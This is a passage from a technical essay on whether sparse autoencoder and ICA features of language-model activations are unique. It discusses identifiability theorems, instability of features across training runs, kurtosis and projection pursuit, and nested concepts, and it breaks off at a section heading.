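If the SAE has more units than there are sources, many different weights satisfy these equations, and some of them contain no source direction. The ReLU network with opposite pairs of units is an extreme example, because it rebuilds every vector whichever way its axes point. Tang and colleagues show a case with four sources in which the loss is close to zero but the learned directions match none of the sources.

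Their loss measures only reconstruction error, with no penalty on active units. If one source is active and only one unit may be active, the rebuilt vector is a multiple of one column of $D$. Zero error then requires that column to lie along $w_i$, so the dictionary must contain every source direction. The extra solutions therefore depend on the SAE being allowed more active units than there are active sources. Their simulations fit this. With 1,000 sources in 768 dimensions, about ten of them active at a time, a ReLU SAE recovered none of the sources and had 2,787 units active on average, while a TopK SAE recovered 85% with 54 active.

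Training can also stop at a poor solution. In their simplest example, two sources lie along two perpendicular axes. One unit responds equally to both, and the other is dead, meaning it never responds. The SAE rebuilds both $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ as $(0.5, 0.5)$. As long as the first unit responds to both sources, changing only the encoder or only the decoder cannot reduce the error. They prove that such solutions exist for every way the encoder can group sources into shared units. Gradient descent need not get stuck at all of them. In the example, changing the encoder and decoder together can turn the shared direction towards one source without raising the error. But the dead unit still receives no gradient, which helps explain why engineers restart dead units during training. Tang and colleagues found that restarting them lowered the final loss of an SAE on the language model Llama 3.1 8B.

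### A precedent from brain scans

Neuroscientists and signal processing researchers had a similar dispute about ICA. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen in many small volumes of the brain, called voxels. Researchers commonly model a scan as a sum of activity maps, each of which rises and falls over time. ICA looks for maps that are independent across voxels.

Daubechies, Roussos and colleagues (2009), in *Independent component analysis for brain fMRI does not select for independence*, argued that there is no physical reason for brain maps to be independent. They applied two popular algorithms, Infomax and FastICA, to scans of people looking at pictures of faces, houses and other objects. After rearranging the scans by category, they used the resulting maps to identify what a person was looking at, with 89% and 82% accuracy. They judged that the maps were surely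 not independent, and attributed the algorithms' success to sparsity.

The two properties are hard to tell apart when maps are very sparse. Suppose two maps are each active in 5% of voxels. Both would be active in 0.25% of voxels if the maps were independent, and in none if they never overlapped. Very sparse maps that barely overlap are therefore close to independent, so we can't tell from the algorithm's success on them which property it needs.

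Daubechies and colleagues also simulated maps with a box of active voxels on a noisy background. Infomax failed on medium and large boxes almost regardless of how they overlapped, which seemed to support their case. In reply, Calhoun, Potluru and colleagues (2013), in *Independent Component Analysis for Brain fMRI Does Indeed Select for Maximal Independence*, repeated the simulation with independent maps, measured the maps' excess kurtosis, and added ICA-EBM, an algorithm that can handle more kinds of distribution. In the table, zero error is perfect separation, and they count errors below 0.1 as good.

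| Box size | Excess kurtosis of the two maps | Error, FastICA | Error, ICA-EBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.88 and 0.81 | 0.038 | 0.039 |
| Medium | 0.26 and 0.09 | 0.146 | 0.049 |
| Large | 0.001 and 0.08 | 0.310 | 0.009 |
| Very large | 5.64 and 5.64 | 0.018 | 0.015 |

FastICA, which uses kurtosis, failed where the kurtosis was close to zero, as expected. It did best on the very large boxes, which were the least sparse by Daubechies and colleagues' measure, which counts values near the background level as zeros. Calhoun and colleagues point out that sparsity depends on which level is treated as zero, and a map with few background voxels would look sparse if measured from the active level. The medium and large boxes are stronger evidence, because ICA-EBM separated them well. I think Calhoun and colleagues were right about the algorithms, but their simulated maps were independent by construction,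 so the results don't show whether real brain maps are independent.

### Testing the assumptions

Realists can reply that every inference from a model depends on the model's assumptions. Statisticians who fit a straight line check whether the residuals curve and whether the line predicts new points. In the same way, a uniqueness theorem plus a successful test of its conditions is a good argument, and the circularity objection applies only to someone who skips the test. This reply seems correct to me, but it works only if there are tests that the method's output could fail.

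Such tests exist for ICA. The algorithm chooses only a rotation, and for some data no rotation makes the components independent. Take the Gaussian vector that a coin toss either keeps or replaces with zero. Whatever axes FastICA returns, each coordinate is zero half the time. If the coordinates were independent, both would be zero a quarter of the time, but both are zero half the time, and a modest sample is enough to reject independence. If the components are independent and non-Gaussian, Comon's theorem implies that no other axes would give independent components. Independence is hard to establish, though. Daubechies and colleagues note that detecting dependence takes large samples, and in 1,280 dimensions there are 818,560 pairs of components to check, before considering dependence among three or more.

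Sparse coding does not require independent sources, so the test is whether the coefficients vary as freely as the theorem requires. On the quarter-circle, describing each point with both features gives two coefficients that trace a curve, whereas two sources with independently varying strengths would fill a region. The point halfway between the features has length 1, but adding the two features at full strength would give a length of about 1.85. An analyst who looked at the joint coefficients would see that something was wrong, even though the dictionary was perfectly reproducible.

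New data provide another test. Dorrell found that real SAEs satisfy his optimality conditions on their training data but increasingly fail them on datasets further from it. Success on new data from the same distribution is less informative, because the two features on the quarter-circle would reconstruct new points as well as old ones. A prediction is useful when rival explanations do not share it, as with the atomic theory's prediction that a broad feature lost in a larger dictionary returns in a still larger one.

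One can also compare a trained SAE with one that could not have learned the sources. Korznikov and colleagues trained baselines of this kind on activations from the language models Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. One baseline fixes the dictionary at random values and trains the rest, and another does the same with the encoder's weights. A third trains the dictionary but keeps each direction's cosine with its random starting direction at 0.8 or more.

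The baselines and fully trained SAEs had nearly equal interpretability scores. On reconstruction, the baselines scored 0.79 and the SAEs 0.85. The baselines scored 0.69 against 0.72 on whether single features pick out labelled concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 on targeted edits to the model's behaviour. A realist therefore can't cite high scores on these measures as evidence that an SAE found the sources.

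The baselines still allow some learning, though. A direction with cosine 0.8 to its starting point can get 36% of its squared length from training, and with a random dictionary, the encoder can still learn when to use each direction. The close scores are therefore stronger evidence against the measures than against sparse coding itself. In simulations by Korznikov and colleagues, with 3,200 equally common sources in 100 dimensions, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the sources. The other three designs recovered almost none, yet still explained about 67% of the variance. When some sources were much rarer than others, TopK recovered 43%, and most of those it missed were rare.

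## The view that sparse features are a useful but non-unique description

A dictionary can be useful even if we cannot show that it matches the sources. A feature for Albert Einstein helps us find passages about him, and a broader feature for scientists helps us sort texts by subject. Neither task requires knowing which direction is the real unit. On the pragmatic view, we should judge a decomposition by what it lets us predict, find or change, and several decompositions can pass that test.

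Leask and colleagues came close to this view after finding that features change with the size of the dictionary. They were unsure whether canonical units exist, and advised researchers to try SAEs of several sizes to see which suits the task. But the analyst chooses the size, so a realist can say that some sizes are wrong. Training an SAE twice with the same settings gives better evidence for non-uniqueness.

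### Two runs from different starting weights

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two TopK SAEs on the output of the sixth MLP in Pythia-160M. Each had 32,768 features, and both processed the same 8 billion tokens from the Pile, Pythia's training data, in the same order. They differed only in their random starting weights.

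SAE features have no natural order, so Paulo and Belrose first paired the features of one SAE with those of another. They used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. They ran it once on the decoder directions and once on the encoder weights, and counted a feature as *shared* if it got the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

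Only 42% of the features were shared. The rest, called orphans, mostly had partners that pointed in quite different directions. Matching each feature to its nearest neighbour instead barely changed the count. For an SAE with 131,072 features on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, the overlap was 30%. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a given SAE still had no match in the other eight. As more SAEs were added, the share of unmatched features fitted a curve that levels off above zero better than one that falls to zero.

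The overlap between runs fell when the SAEs had more features or a larger $k$, and rose with longer training. On GPT-2, ReLU SAEs trained with an L1 penalty, which adds the sum of the coefficients to the loss, overlapped more between runs than TopK SAEs did. Earlier studies had found more than 90% overlap on GPT-2, but with ReLU SAEs and smaller dictionaries.

Paulo and Belrose also had a language model describe each feature, and scored how well the description predicted where the feature was active. Shared features scored higher on average, though some orphans had good descriptions. One orphan responds to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases and scored 0.87, while its partner in the other SAE responds to fragments of words and scored 0.56. They chose their examples to show this contrast, so most pairs are less striking. They concluded that SAE features are a "pragmatically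 useful decomposition of activation space", and not a complete list of the features the model truly uses.

### Which features come back

Two runs are too few to distinguish a feature that always reappears from one that reappeared by luck. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) therefore trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 features and $k = 64$, on the same activations from the middle of GPT-2. For each feature in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs had a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. They called a feature *stable* if it reappeared in at least 95% of the runs and *unstable* if it reappeared in at most 5%.

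On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the runs. About half the features were stable and a tenth were unstable. The 75% is not directly comparable with the 42% from Pythia, because Gerasimov and colleagues used a different model and a smaller dictionary, and did not require the encoder weights to match.

To test how much each group matters, they removed features from the reconstruction. Removing stable features at random worsened both the reconstruction and GPT-2's next-token predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. A stable feature is active on about 0.44% of tokens and an unstable one on 0.18%, so the larger unstable group had more activations in total but still mattered less. This also suggests that unstable features vary because the loss hardly depends on them, so training only weakly constrains their directions.

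Descriptions of what unstable features respond to often mention parts of words, such as "the substring 'Tor' at the start of words", while descriptions of stable features more often involve phrases and grammatical roles. The word "substring" occurs in 39% of the descriptions of unstable features and 11% of those of stable features.

Gerasimov and colleagues ran the same procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights. Few of the resulting features were stable, although many still had high-scoring descriptions. Testing reproducibility can therefore reveal a problem that description scores do not reveal. The result also weakens the evidence from well-described orphans, since a good description does not show that the other run failed to find a real feature.

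### A subspace without its axes

Although the unstable features differ from run to run, they lie in similar regions. In equal-sized samples, the unstable directions had an effective rank of about 450 to 500 in GPT-2's 768-dimensional space, and the stable ones about 620. The region that the unstable features filled in one run was a good approximation to the region in another, and a classifier trained to recognise unstable directions in one run did almost as well on other runs. But this overlap locates the unstable features only roughly, because a random direction would already have about 65% of its squared length inside a 500-dimensional region.

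They used a synthetic example with 100 sources in 32 dimensions to show how such regions could arise. Eighty sources point in general directions, and the other 20 lie in one plane. Each data point is the sum of eight sources, all with coefficient one. TopK SAEs with $k = 8$ found the 80 general directions almost perfectly in every run. A feature from the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of the runs, even though the region these features filled was similar from run to run.

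The uniqueness theorems for sparse codes do not apply to this dictionary, because they require a spark greater than 16 and its spark is 3. In about half the data points, two or more of the active sources lie in the plane, and many other pairs of directions in that plane would give the same sum.

Independent component analysis has a similar limit. If several sources are Gaussian, it can recover the subspace they span but not the individual sources.

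The parallel is imperfect because the Gaussian limit is a property of the data that no method can overcome, whereas the data in the synthetic example do contain information about the 20 directions. Gerasimov and colleagues took the points where exactly one unstable feature was active and subtracted the part of each point that the stable features explained. Each remainder was close to a single source in the plane, so the remainders clustered around the true directions. Replacing the unstable features with the cluster centres brought them much closer to the true sources. This required knowing the number of sources in the plane, so it is a diagnosis and not a practical method, but it shows that the SAE lost information that was in the data. Gerasimov and colleagues do not claim that every unstable feature in GPT-2 arises in this way.

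### Why runs disagree

Two training runs can produce different features because of a symmetry of the problem, because the loss has several distinct best solutions, or because training stopped before reaching a best solution. More training can help only in the last case.

A symmetry is a change to the solution that leaves the loss exactly the same. Reordering the features is a symmetry, and so is rotating them within a Gaussian subspace. Matching the features removes the first. Symmetries can also enter before anyone trains an SAE. *Features of SAEs are universal*, a LessWrong post, describes nine copies of Pythia-70M that started from different random weights. Moving an SAE from one copy to another without adjustment gave very bad reconstructions, which the post attributes to an unknown rotation between the copies. If solutions disagree because of a symmetry, the analyst can still report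 whatever the symmetry leaves unchanged, such as the Gaussian subspace.

Distinct optima are equally good best solutions that no symmetry maps onto each other. In the earlier example, each input has one of three colours and one of three shapes, always at the same strength. An SAE with nine features and $k = 2$ can use six features for the individual colours and shapes and leave three unused, or it can use all nine for the colour-shape combinations. Both solutions reconstruct every input exactly, and no reordering or rotation turns one into the other. More inputs of the same kind would not distinguish them, but inputs in which the strengths of colour and shape vary independently would.

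When training is at fault, the loss may have a single best solution that the runs do not reach. Training can stall this way in Tang and colleagues' example of a dead unit, and the standard SAE's poor score in Wang and colleagues' synthetic test is another sign of the problem. If two runs end with clearly different losses, at least one has not reached the best solution. If the losses are equal, the runs may differ because of a symmetry or distinct optima, or because both stopped at equally poor solutions.

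Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to the non-convexity of the loss, which gives it many local optima. But non-convexity alone does not identify the cause, because averaging an SAE with a reordered copy of itself can give a worse SAE even though both have the same features. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) separate the causes more clearly in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*. They prove that an SAE trained on a random fraction of the data converges to the same features as one trained on all of it, if the features are identifiable and training approaches the best solution. Better reconstruction with more data does not establish either condition.

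For GPT-2, insufficient training explains only part of the disagreement. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on up to 10 billion tokens, ten times their usual amount, and about 8% of the features were still unstable. The remaining instability could come from runs getting stuck at poor solutions that more training would not improve.

Their comparison of SAE types bears on the other two causes.

| SAE type | Active features per token | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
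|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| ReLU with L1 | 91 | 85.6% | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |

A rotation-invariant subspace in the activations should make every type of SAE unstable, yet the ReLU SAEs have almost no unstable features. They may leave such a subspace out, since they explain less variance than most of the TopK SAEs. But the ReLU SAE with 91 active features explains almost as much variance as the TopK SAE with 32, and it has about a ninth as many unstable features. Much of the instability therefore seems to come from the TopK objective or its training rather than from a symmetry of the activations.

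The ReLU features' greater stability does not make them more accurate. By Dorrell's result, an L1 penalty discourages having a child feature alongside its parent, so every run could arrive at the same wrong description of nested concepts.

### The realist reply

Peng and colleagues reply that the recovery principle predicts variation between runs when a dictionary has fewer features than there are atoms, since it guarantees recovery of only the most common atoms.

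The evidence partly supports them. Paulo and Belrose found that the most frequently active features tend to appear in all nine SAEs and the rarest in only one, and Gerasimov and colleagues found the same on GPT-2. However, Paulo and Belrose also found a significant number of orphans more active than features shared by every run. A realist could say that these orphans are mixtures of atoms, since two small dictionaries could mix the same common atoms in different ways. For example, one feature in Peng and colleagues' 4,096-feature Gemini SAE responds to mathematical transforms, the Transformers franchise and electrical transformers, while their largest SAE has separate features for each. But the recovery principle implies that common enough atoms should appear unmixed, so frequent orphans count against it unless the dictionary is far too small or $k$ is wrong.

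If dictionaries disagree because they are too small, larger ones should eventually agree more. Paulo and Belrose found that the overlap fell as they added features. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable share of features on one layer of GPT-2 fell from 8.0% with 16,384 features to 5.1% with 65,536, but on one layer of Pythia-160M it rose from 6.2% to 46.8%. Nobody knows how many atoms a network would have, so a realist can attribute any of these results to dictionaries that are still too small. Partial overlap is therefore weak evidence for either side.

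The two views may be easier to reconcile for individual features than for whole dictionaries. A realist could claim the stable half of GPT-2's features as real units and concede that the rest depend on the training run. A pragmatist could agree that the stable features reflect something in the trained network, since few features are stable when the network's weights are random. But the quarter-circle example showed that a stable feature need not correspond to a source.

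### Uses that survive a change of dictionary

The pragmatic view depends on different dictionaries being about equally useful, and Ghosh and colleagues found some evidence that they are. They compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with counterparts trained on 500 million. For one type of SAE on Gemma-2-2B, only 2%, 17% and 29% of the features matched, respectively, by Paulo and Belrose's definition. Yet the shorter runs' reconstructions were close to those of the longest run, and their single features identified labelled concepts about as well. Results on removing a topic from the model's knowledge varied much more.

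These matches may overstate how far independent runs would agree. In two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues show, the features have the same position in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely unless both SAEs started from the same weights. The similar scores also give pragmatists only limited support, because Korznikov and colleagues obtained nearly equal scores with partly random SAEs. If almost any dictionary is about as useful, usefulness is no reason to prefer a trained SAE.

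Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026), in *PHYSSAE*, make a more ambitious claim about networks that learn to solve physical equations. They trained three SAEs on each network, and only 1% to 2% of the features matched across them. Removing a feature that tracked a physical quantity still changed the solution in a small part of space and time, and they describe this effect as stable. But the stability they report is across retrained networks. They removed features from only one SAE per network, so they did not test whether a second SAE on the same network would give the same effect.

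A feature whose activity predicts a labelled concept on new inputs is a good detector even if another SAE has no such feature. A non-unique feature can also be useful for editing a model, as long as the analyst measures how the edit changes the model's behaviour. SAEs can suggest hypotheses, such as that a network tracks Supreme Court citations, which researchers can then test without the SAE.

Some uses require uniqueness. Paulo and Belrose mention the hope that listing all of a model's features could show that it will never lie. A list from one run cannot show this, because a feature missing from the list may still be in the network. Counting a model's features and dividing an output among them also require uniqueness. In the two-dimensional example at the start, the coordinates contributed 6 and 4 to the output of 10 on the original axes, and 10 and 0 on the rotated ones. Both divisions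 are arithmetically correct, so an analyst who wants to say which feature caused the output needs a reason to prefer one set of axes. Ghosh and colleagues recommend that researchers check whether features are reproducible whenever they study individual features.

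## Are network activations non-Gaussian in the way the theorems need?

If a network's activations came from independent non-Gaussian sources, Comon's theorem would give an analyst a reason to prefer one set of axes. Plotting histograms of the activations along a few random directions is an uninformative test of whether the sources are non-Gaussian, because in a space with hundreds of dimensions almost every direction can give a nearly Gaussian histogram even when the sources are far from Gaussian.

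### Why random directions look Gaussian

Suppose that activations with 768 dimensions, the width of GPT-2 Small, are mixtures of 768 independent Laplace sources, and that we have whitened them. Along a source axis the excess kurtosis is 3. Along a unit vector $w$, written in source coordinates, it is $3\sum_j w_j^4$. If we choose $w$ uniformly at random in $d$ dimensions, each $w_j^4$ averages $3/(d(d+2))$, so the expected excess kurtosis is

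$$3 \cdot d \cdot \frac{3}{d(d+2)} = \frac{9}{d+2} = \frac{9}{770} \approx 0.012.$$

An estimate from a million activations has a standard error of about 0.005, so even that many would barely distinguish this value from zero.

Diaconis and Freedman (1984), in *Asymptotics of Graphical Projection Pursuit*, proved a more general result that does not need independent sources. Take a large set of points in many dimensions and project all of them onto one random direction. As the numbers of points and dimensions grow, most directions give a nearly Gaussian histogram if two conditions hold:

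1. Nearly all the points have about the same length.
2. Nearly all pairs of points are about perpendicular.

The projection of a point $x$ onto a random direction is approximately Gaussian with variance $\|x\|^2/d$. If all the points have the same length and are perpendicular to each other, their projections have the same variance and are nearly independent, so they behave like independent draws from a single Gaussian. *Quantitative asymptotics of graphical projection pursuit* (2008) extends the result to fixed numbers of points and dimensions.

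The Laplace example meets both conditions. The squared length of a point typically differs from 768 by about 8%, and the cosine between two points is typically about 0.04. Points on a quarter-circle fail the second condition because many pairs are far from perpendicular. Activations that share a large average also fail it until one subtracts that average.

So a Gaussian histogram along a random direction is not evidence against non-Gaussian sources, and the informative directions are the rare ones whose histograms are not Gaussian. This is the rationale for *projection pursuit*, a method that Jerome Friedman and John Tukey named in 1974. It scores each projection by how much structure it shows and searches for the highest scores. Friedman and Tukey's score favoured directions along which the points spread widely overall but bunch together locally. In a 1985 review, Peter Huber argued for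 treating the Gaussian as the least interesting projection and scoring others by how far they depart from it. FastICA is a search of this kind on whitened data.

The search has to be guided, because randomly chosen directions would almost never work. Even a direction with a cosine of 0.5 to one of the Laplace axes has an excess kurtosis of only about 0.19. The chance that a random direction in 768 dimensions comes that close to any of the 768 axes is less than one in $10^{46}$.

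### From word embeddings to running text

Researchers first applied this kind of search to word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector. Hiroaki Yamagiwa and co-authors reported in 2023 that ICA finds meaningful directions in word and image embeddings, and that these are consistent across languages and between words and images.

Musil and Mareček (2024), in *Exploring Interpretability of Independent Components of Word Embeddings*, trained 512-dimensional embeddings on a corpus of mostly news text and tested both ends of each component with a word intrusion task. People found the intruder, the word that did not belong, in 42% of the tests for ICA components and 31% for the original coordinates, against 20% by chance. Most components seemed to have a meaning at only one end, so even a perfect method would score well below 100%. GPT-3.5 found 467 of 1,024 intruders for ICA components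 and 274 for principal components. Two ICA runs on the same embeddings also agreed on a large proportion of the components.

Musil and Mareček (2024), in *Transforming Hidden States into Binary Semantic Features*, then studied the language model Llama 3. They put each of 250,000 words into the same short prompt about its meaning, recorded the activation at the last token, reduced the activations to 512 or 1,024 dimensions, and ran FastICA. Some components corresponded to musical instruments, pharmaceuticals and more than 20 languages. Because the prompt was always the same, the experiment tested how the model represents isolated words, not running text.

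Liu and Han (2026), in *ICA Lens*, sampled one million residual-stream activations per layer from GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base as the models processed documents from the Pile. Standard FastICA stops only when every component has settled, which happened in 2 of 12 layers on GPT-2's raw activations. Dividing each activation by its length before centring and whitening raised the number to 8, and accepting a layer once 95% of its components had settled raised it to 10. For the remaining layers, they repeatedly halved the number of components until the fit passed.

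They then measured the excess kurtosis of the length-normalised activations along three kinds of direction. In all three models, the activations were close to Gaussian along random directions, clearly less so along the decoder directions of public SAEs, and least Gaussian along ICA directions. The ICA result is unsurprising, since ICA searches for non-Gaussian directions. The SAE result is more informative because SAEs are trained for reconstruction and sparsity, not kurtosis, although sparse coefficients do tend to have heavy tails.

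Liu and Han also sampled 50 settled components from each model for experts to label. The experts labelled 142 of the 150, 127 of them with high confidence. A second expert tested those 127 labels with new prompts and judged 121 supported and 6 partly supported. For example, advice to video-game players scored 21.5 on a component labelled as gaming language, while a similarly worded sentence about waiting for dinner guests scored 0.2.

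In the list of components that accompanies the audit, half of those from GPT-2 have an excess kurtosis of 24 or more, eight times the Laplace value. Components with low kurtosis were harder to label. Across the three models, ten components have an excess kurtosis of 1.2 or less. The experts could not label six of these and had low confidence in three. They had either problem with only six of the other 140. ICA cannot fix the axes of nearly Gaussian sources, which would explain why these components look meaningless. The audit may understate how common such components are, because it drew only from components that had settled.

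Very high kurtosis often comes from a variable that is rarely on. A variable that is on for a fraction $p$ of tokens and off for the rest has an excess kurtosis of $1/(p(1-p)) - 6$. GPT-2's component for the word "after" has an excess kurtosis of 298, the same as a variable that is on for about one token in 300. Liu and Han found that components with higher kurtosis tend to need less preceding text to become active, with rank correlations between $-0.41$ and $-0.50$. Components that follow a topic or a long-range pattern are usually closer to Gaussian, so a method that selects for extreme kurtosis will find single words more easily than broad concepts.

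ICA also did well on SAEBench, a set of tests for SAE features. One test selects the few features that best separate labelled texts and trains a classifier on them alone. ICA was about as good as the public SAEs and better than principal components. Another test deletes the features most associated with a topic and measures whether this harms a classifier for that topic more than classifiers for other topics. ICA did better than the SAEs when the number of deleted features was small or moderate, and the SAEs caught up when it was large. Liu and Han caution that this test is sensitive to its settings. Korznikov and colleagues found that partly random SAEs score almost as well as trained ones on similar tests, so these results are weak evidence that ICA found the sources.

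ICA and SAEs do not find the same directions. For each audited ICA component, Liu and Han looked up the closest SAE direction in the same layer. The median cosine was between 0.42 and 0.44 in all three models, and individual cosines ranged from 0.08 to 0.75. In GPT-2's 768 dimensions, the closest of 30,000 random directions would typically have a cosine of about 0.15, so the overlap is greater than chance. But the medians are far below the 0.7 that Peng and colleagues required for a match. Some difference is inevitable, because an SAE can have tens of thousands of features, while classical ICA can have at most one component per dimension. Barez and colleagues list this limit among the reasons why ICA may not suit activations.

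### When vector length makes every direction heavy-tailed

High kurtosis can come from variation in the lengths of the vectors, without any special axis. In the earlier example, a coin toss either kept a Gaussian vector or replaced it with zero, which gave an excess kurtosis of 3 in every direction. Any large enough variation in length also produces high kurtosis in every direction, and we can calculate how much it adds.

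Let $z$ be a whitened activation in $d$ dimensions. Averaged over all unit vectors $w$, the fourth power of the projection $w^\top z$ is $3\|z\|^4/(d(d+2))$. It depends on the length of $z$ and not on its direction. If $V$ is the variance of the squared length $\|z\|^2$ across the data, the excess kurtosis averaged over all directions is therefore

$$\frac{3(V - 2d)}{d(d+2)}.$$

The formula holds for any whitened data with a finite fourth moment. For a Gaussian, $V = 2d$ and the result is zero. For independent Laplace sources, $V = 5d$, which gives the earlier $9/(d+2)$. If one activation in a thousand is ten times as long as the rest, and the activations point equally in all directions, the formula gives about 24 and every direction has this value. That is as high as the typical GPT-2 component in the audit, even though this distribution has no preferred axes.

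The Diaconis-Freedman theorem does not cover data vectors of differing lengths. *On Low-Dimensional Projections of High-Dimensional Distributions* (2011) describes the more general case, in which most projections look like a mixture of mean-zero Gaussians with different variances. Such a mixture has heavier tails than a single Gaussian. *A concentration theorem for projections* (2012) notes that independent coordinates lead to a single Gaussian.

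This problem arose in models of natural images long before anyone ran ICA on a language model. ICA on small patches of photographs produces filters that respond to edges at particular orientations, much as some cells in the visual cortex do. Each filter's output is far more peaked than a Gaussian, but this is weaker evidence for independent sources than it seems. *Natural Image Coding in V1* describes whitened image patches as sharing the Gaussian's spherical symmetry, so that much of the non-Gaussian shape is the same in every direction.

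Matthias Bethge reported in 2006 that ICA removed only slightly more of the dependence between filter outputs than ordinary decorrelation did. Siwei Lyu and Eero Simoncelli found in 2009 that rescaling each vector's length removed more dependence than ICA. Such a rescaling cannot favour any axis because, as *Temporal Adaptation Enhances Efficient Contrast Gain Control on Natural Images* explains, the new length depends only on the old length and not on the vector's direction.

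ICA would not favor edges over any other pattern if image patches had a perfectly round distribution, so the edge filters show that the distribution is at least somewhat non-round. But the example also shows that ICA can return meaningful, heavy-tailed components from data that its model of independent sources describes poorly. Meaningful labels and high kurtosis are therefore not enough to show that network activations fit the model.

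### What length normalisation leaves open

Liu and Han divided each activation by its length to make FastICA converge, so a few very long activations cannot have directly produced their kurtosis values. But they normalised before whitening, which stretches some directions more than others, so activations of equal length can have very different lengths afterwards.

Normalisation can even create heavy tails. Suppose that activations are exactly Gaussian with mean zero, and that ten of the 768 directions carry nearly all the variance, in equal shares. Whitening these activations leaves no preferred axes. But if we divide each activation by its length before whitening, we divide by roughly the length of its ten large coordinates, which varies between activations. Each of the other 758 coordinates then approximately follows a Student $t$-distribution with ten degrees of freedom, whose excess kurtosis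 is $6/(10-4) = 1$. Along the ten large directions, the excess kurtosis is about $-0.5$.

Kurtosis now differs between directions, but we can still rotate the 758 small directions among themselves without changing the whitened distribution. ICA would return axes there with an excess kurtosis of about 1, and another run could return different ones. A random direction in the original space would have an excess kurtosis of about $-0.5$, because the ten large coordinates would dominate it. An analyst who compared the two would find heavier tails in the ICA directions than in random ones, although the data came from a Gaussian.

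This example matters for *ICA Lens* because Liu and Han drew their random directions in the original activation space, and trained transformers also have very uneven variance, with a few coordinates that reach extreme values. The whitened activations could therefore still vary in length, even though projections onto those random directions were near-Gaussian. Random directions drawn after whitening would be a better comparison, because their average kurtosis measures this variation.

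The tests with new prompts are harder to explain by activation length. The component for "after" scored about $-22$ on two sentences containing the word, and it ranked first among all components at that token. When the experts replaced "after" with "when" or "through", the score shrank to between $-1.0$ and 1.5, and the component ranked 18th or lower. A long activation would increase the size of many components' scores together, but it would not explain why one chosen component ranks first on one word and drops when the word changes. At least for components like this one, the activations have structure along a specific direction.

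### Evidence for structure along particular axes

The average kurtosis over whitened directions depends only on the lengths of the whitened activations, so information about axes has to come from how kurtosis varies around that average. One could estimate the part that length explains by keeping the length of each whitened activation, replacing its direction with a random one, and running ICA on the result. This would show how much kurtosis ICA can find when there are no axes. If ICA found much higher kurtosis in the real activations, the difference would come from their directions.

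The comparison should use activations held out from the FastICA fit. With a finite sample, an axis can gain kurtosis by pointing at a single activation, which is the same failure that limits varimax in small samples. For a typical activation, the gain from fitting $m$ components to $n$ activations is about $m^2/n$. With a million activations, that is 0.6 for 768 components and about 4 for 2,048. Most of the audited components have kurtosis well above these values, but an activation with an unusually large norm could produce a larger gain that would disappear on new data.

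Higher kurtosis on new data would still not be enough to support an axis. In the example with ten large directions, the 758 small ones all have higher kurtosis than the rest, but no axis among them stands out. The kurtosis would have to fall as one turns from the axis towards other directions with similar variance, as it does between the two Laplace axes. Runs that start from different random weights should also find the same axis.

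A search for non-Gaussian directions can account for variation in vector length. *Projection pursuit via kernel mean embeddings* (Duembgen, 2024) scores each projection by how much it differs from a mixture of Gaussians estimated from the data, rather than from a single Gaussian. A round cloud of vectors with varying lengths would then score low in every direction if the mixture fitted it well, even though its kurtosis was high.

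Another approach is to compare models of the whole distribution. *How Sensitive Is the Human Visual System to the Local Statistics* tested five models of image patches: one that captured only correlations, ICA, a spherical model, a variant of the spherical model whose contours can have corners instead of being circular, and a mixture of several elliptical clouds. One could fit similar models to whitened activations and see which gives the highest probability to new ones. If a spherical model with a flexible distribution of lengths did better than ICA, most of the non-Gaussian shape would come from length. Contours far from circular would be evidence of axes even if the coordinates were not independent.

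Comon's theorem also needs independence, which high kurtosis does not establish. The length formula gives a simple test. If the components of a whitened activation are independent and their average excess kurtosis is $\bar{k}$, the variance of the squared length is $V = d(\bar{k} + 2)$, and the average excess kurtosis over random whitened directions is $3\bar{k}/(d+2)$. The 50 GPT-2 components in the audit have an average excess kurtosis of about 44, although they come from different layers. If a 768-dimensional layer had independent components with that average, its average excess kurtosis over random whitened directions should be about 0.17. A much larger value would mean that the components tend to be strongly active on the same tokens, and so are not independent.

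## What happens when concepts are correlated or nested

Every dog is an animal, so a network that represents both concepts should never represent "dog" without "animal". These concepts are not independent, so Comon's theorem does not apply. They also don't occur in all combinations, a condition that the uniqueness theorems for sparse coding rely on. If one concept only makes another more likely, the two are still not independent, but they can occur in all combinations.

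The simplest nested data have three kinds of text: no animal, an animal that is not a dog, and a dog. Let $a$ and $d$ be perpendicular unit directions for "animal" and "dog", and let each source have strength 1 whenever it is active. The activations are the points $0$, $a$ and $a + d$. No choice of axes makes the coordinates of these points independent. Independent coordinates take every combination of their values, and three points can do that only if they lie on one line. If the three kinds of text are equally common, whitening turns the points into an equilateral triangle. Its excess kurtosis is $-1.5$ in every direction, as for the circle, so the kurtosis version of FastICA returns whichever direction it starts from.

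Sparse coding can't determine the axes either. A dictionary with directions $a$ and $d$ reconstructs all three points exactly, and so does one with directions $a$ and $(a+d)/\sqrt2$.

### Why sparsity favours the merged direction

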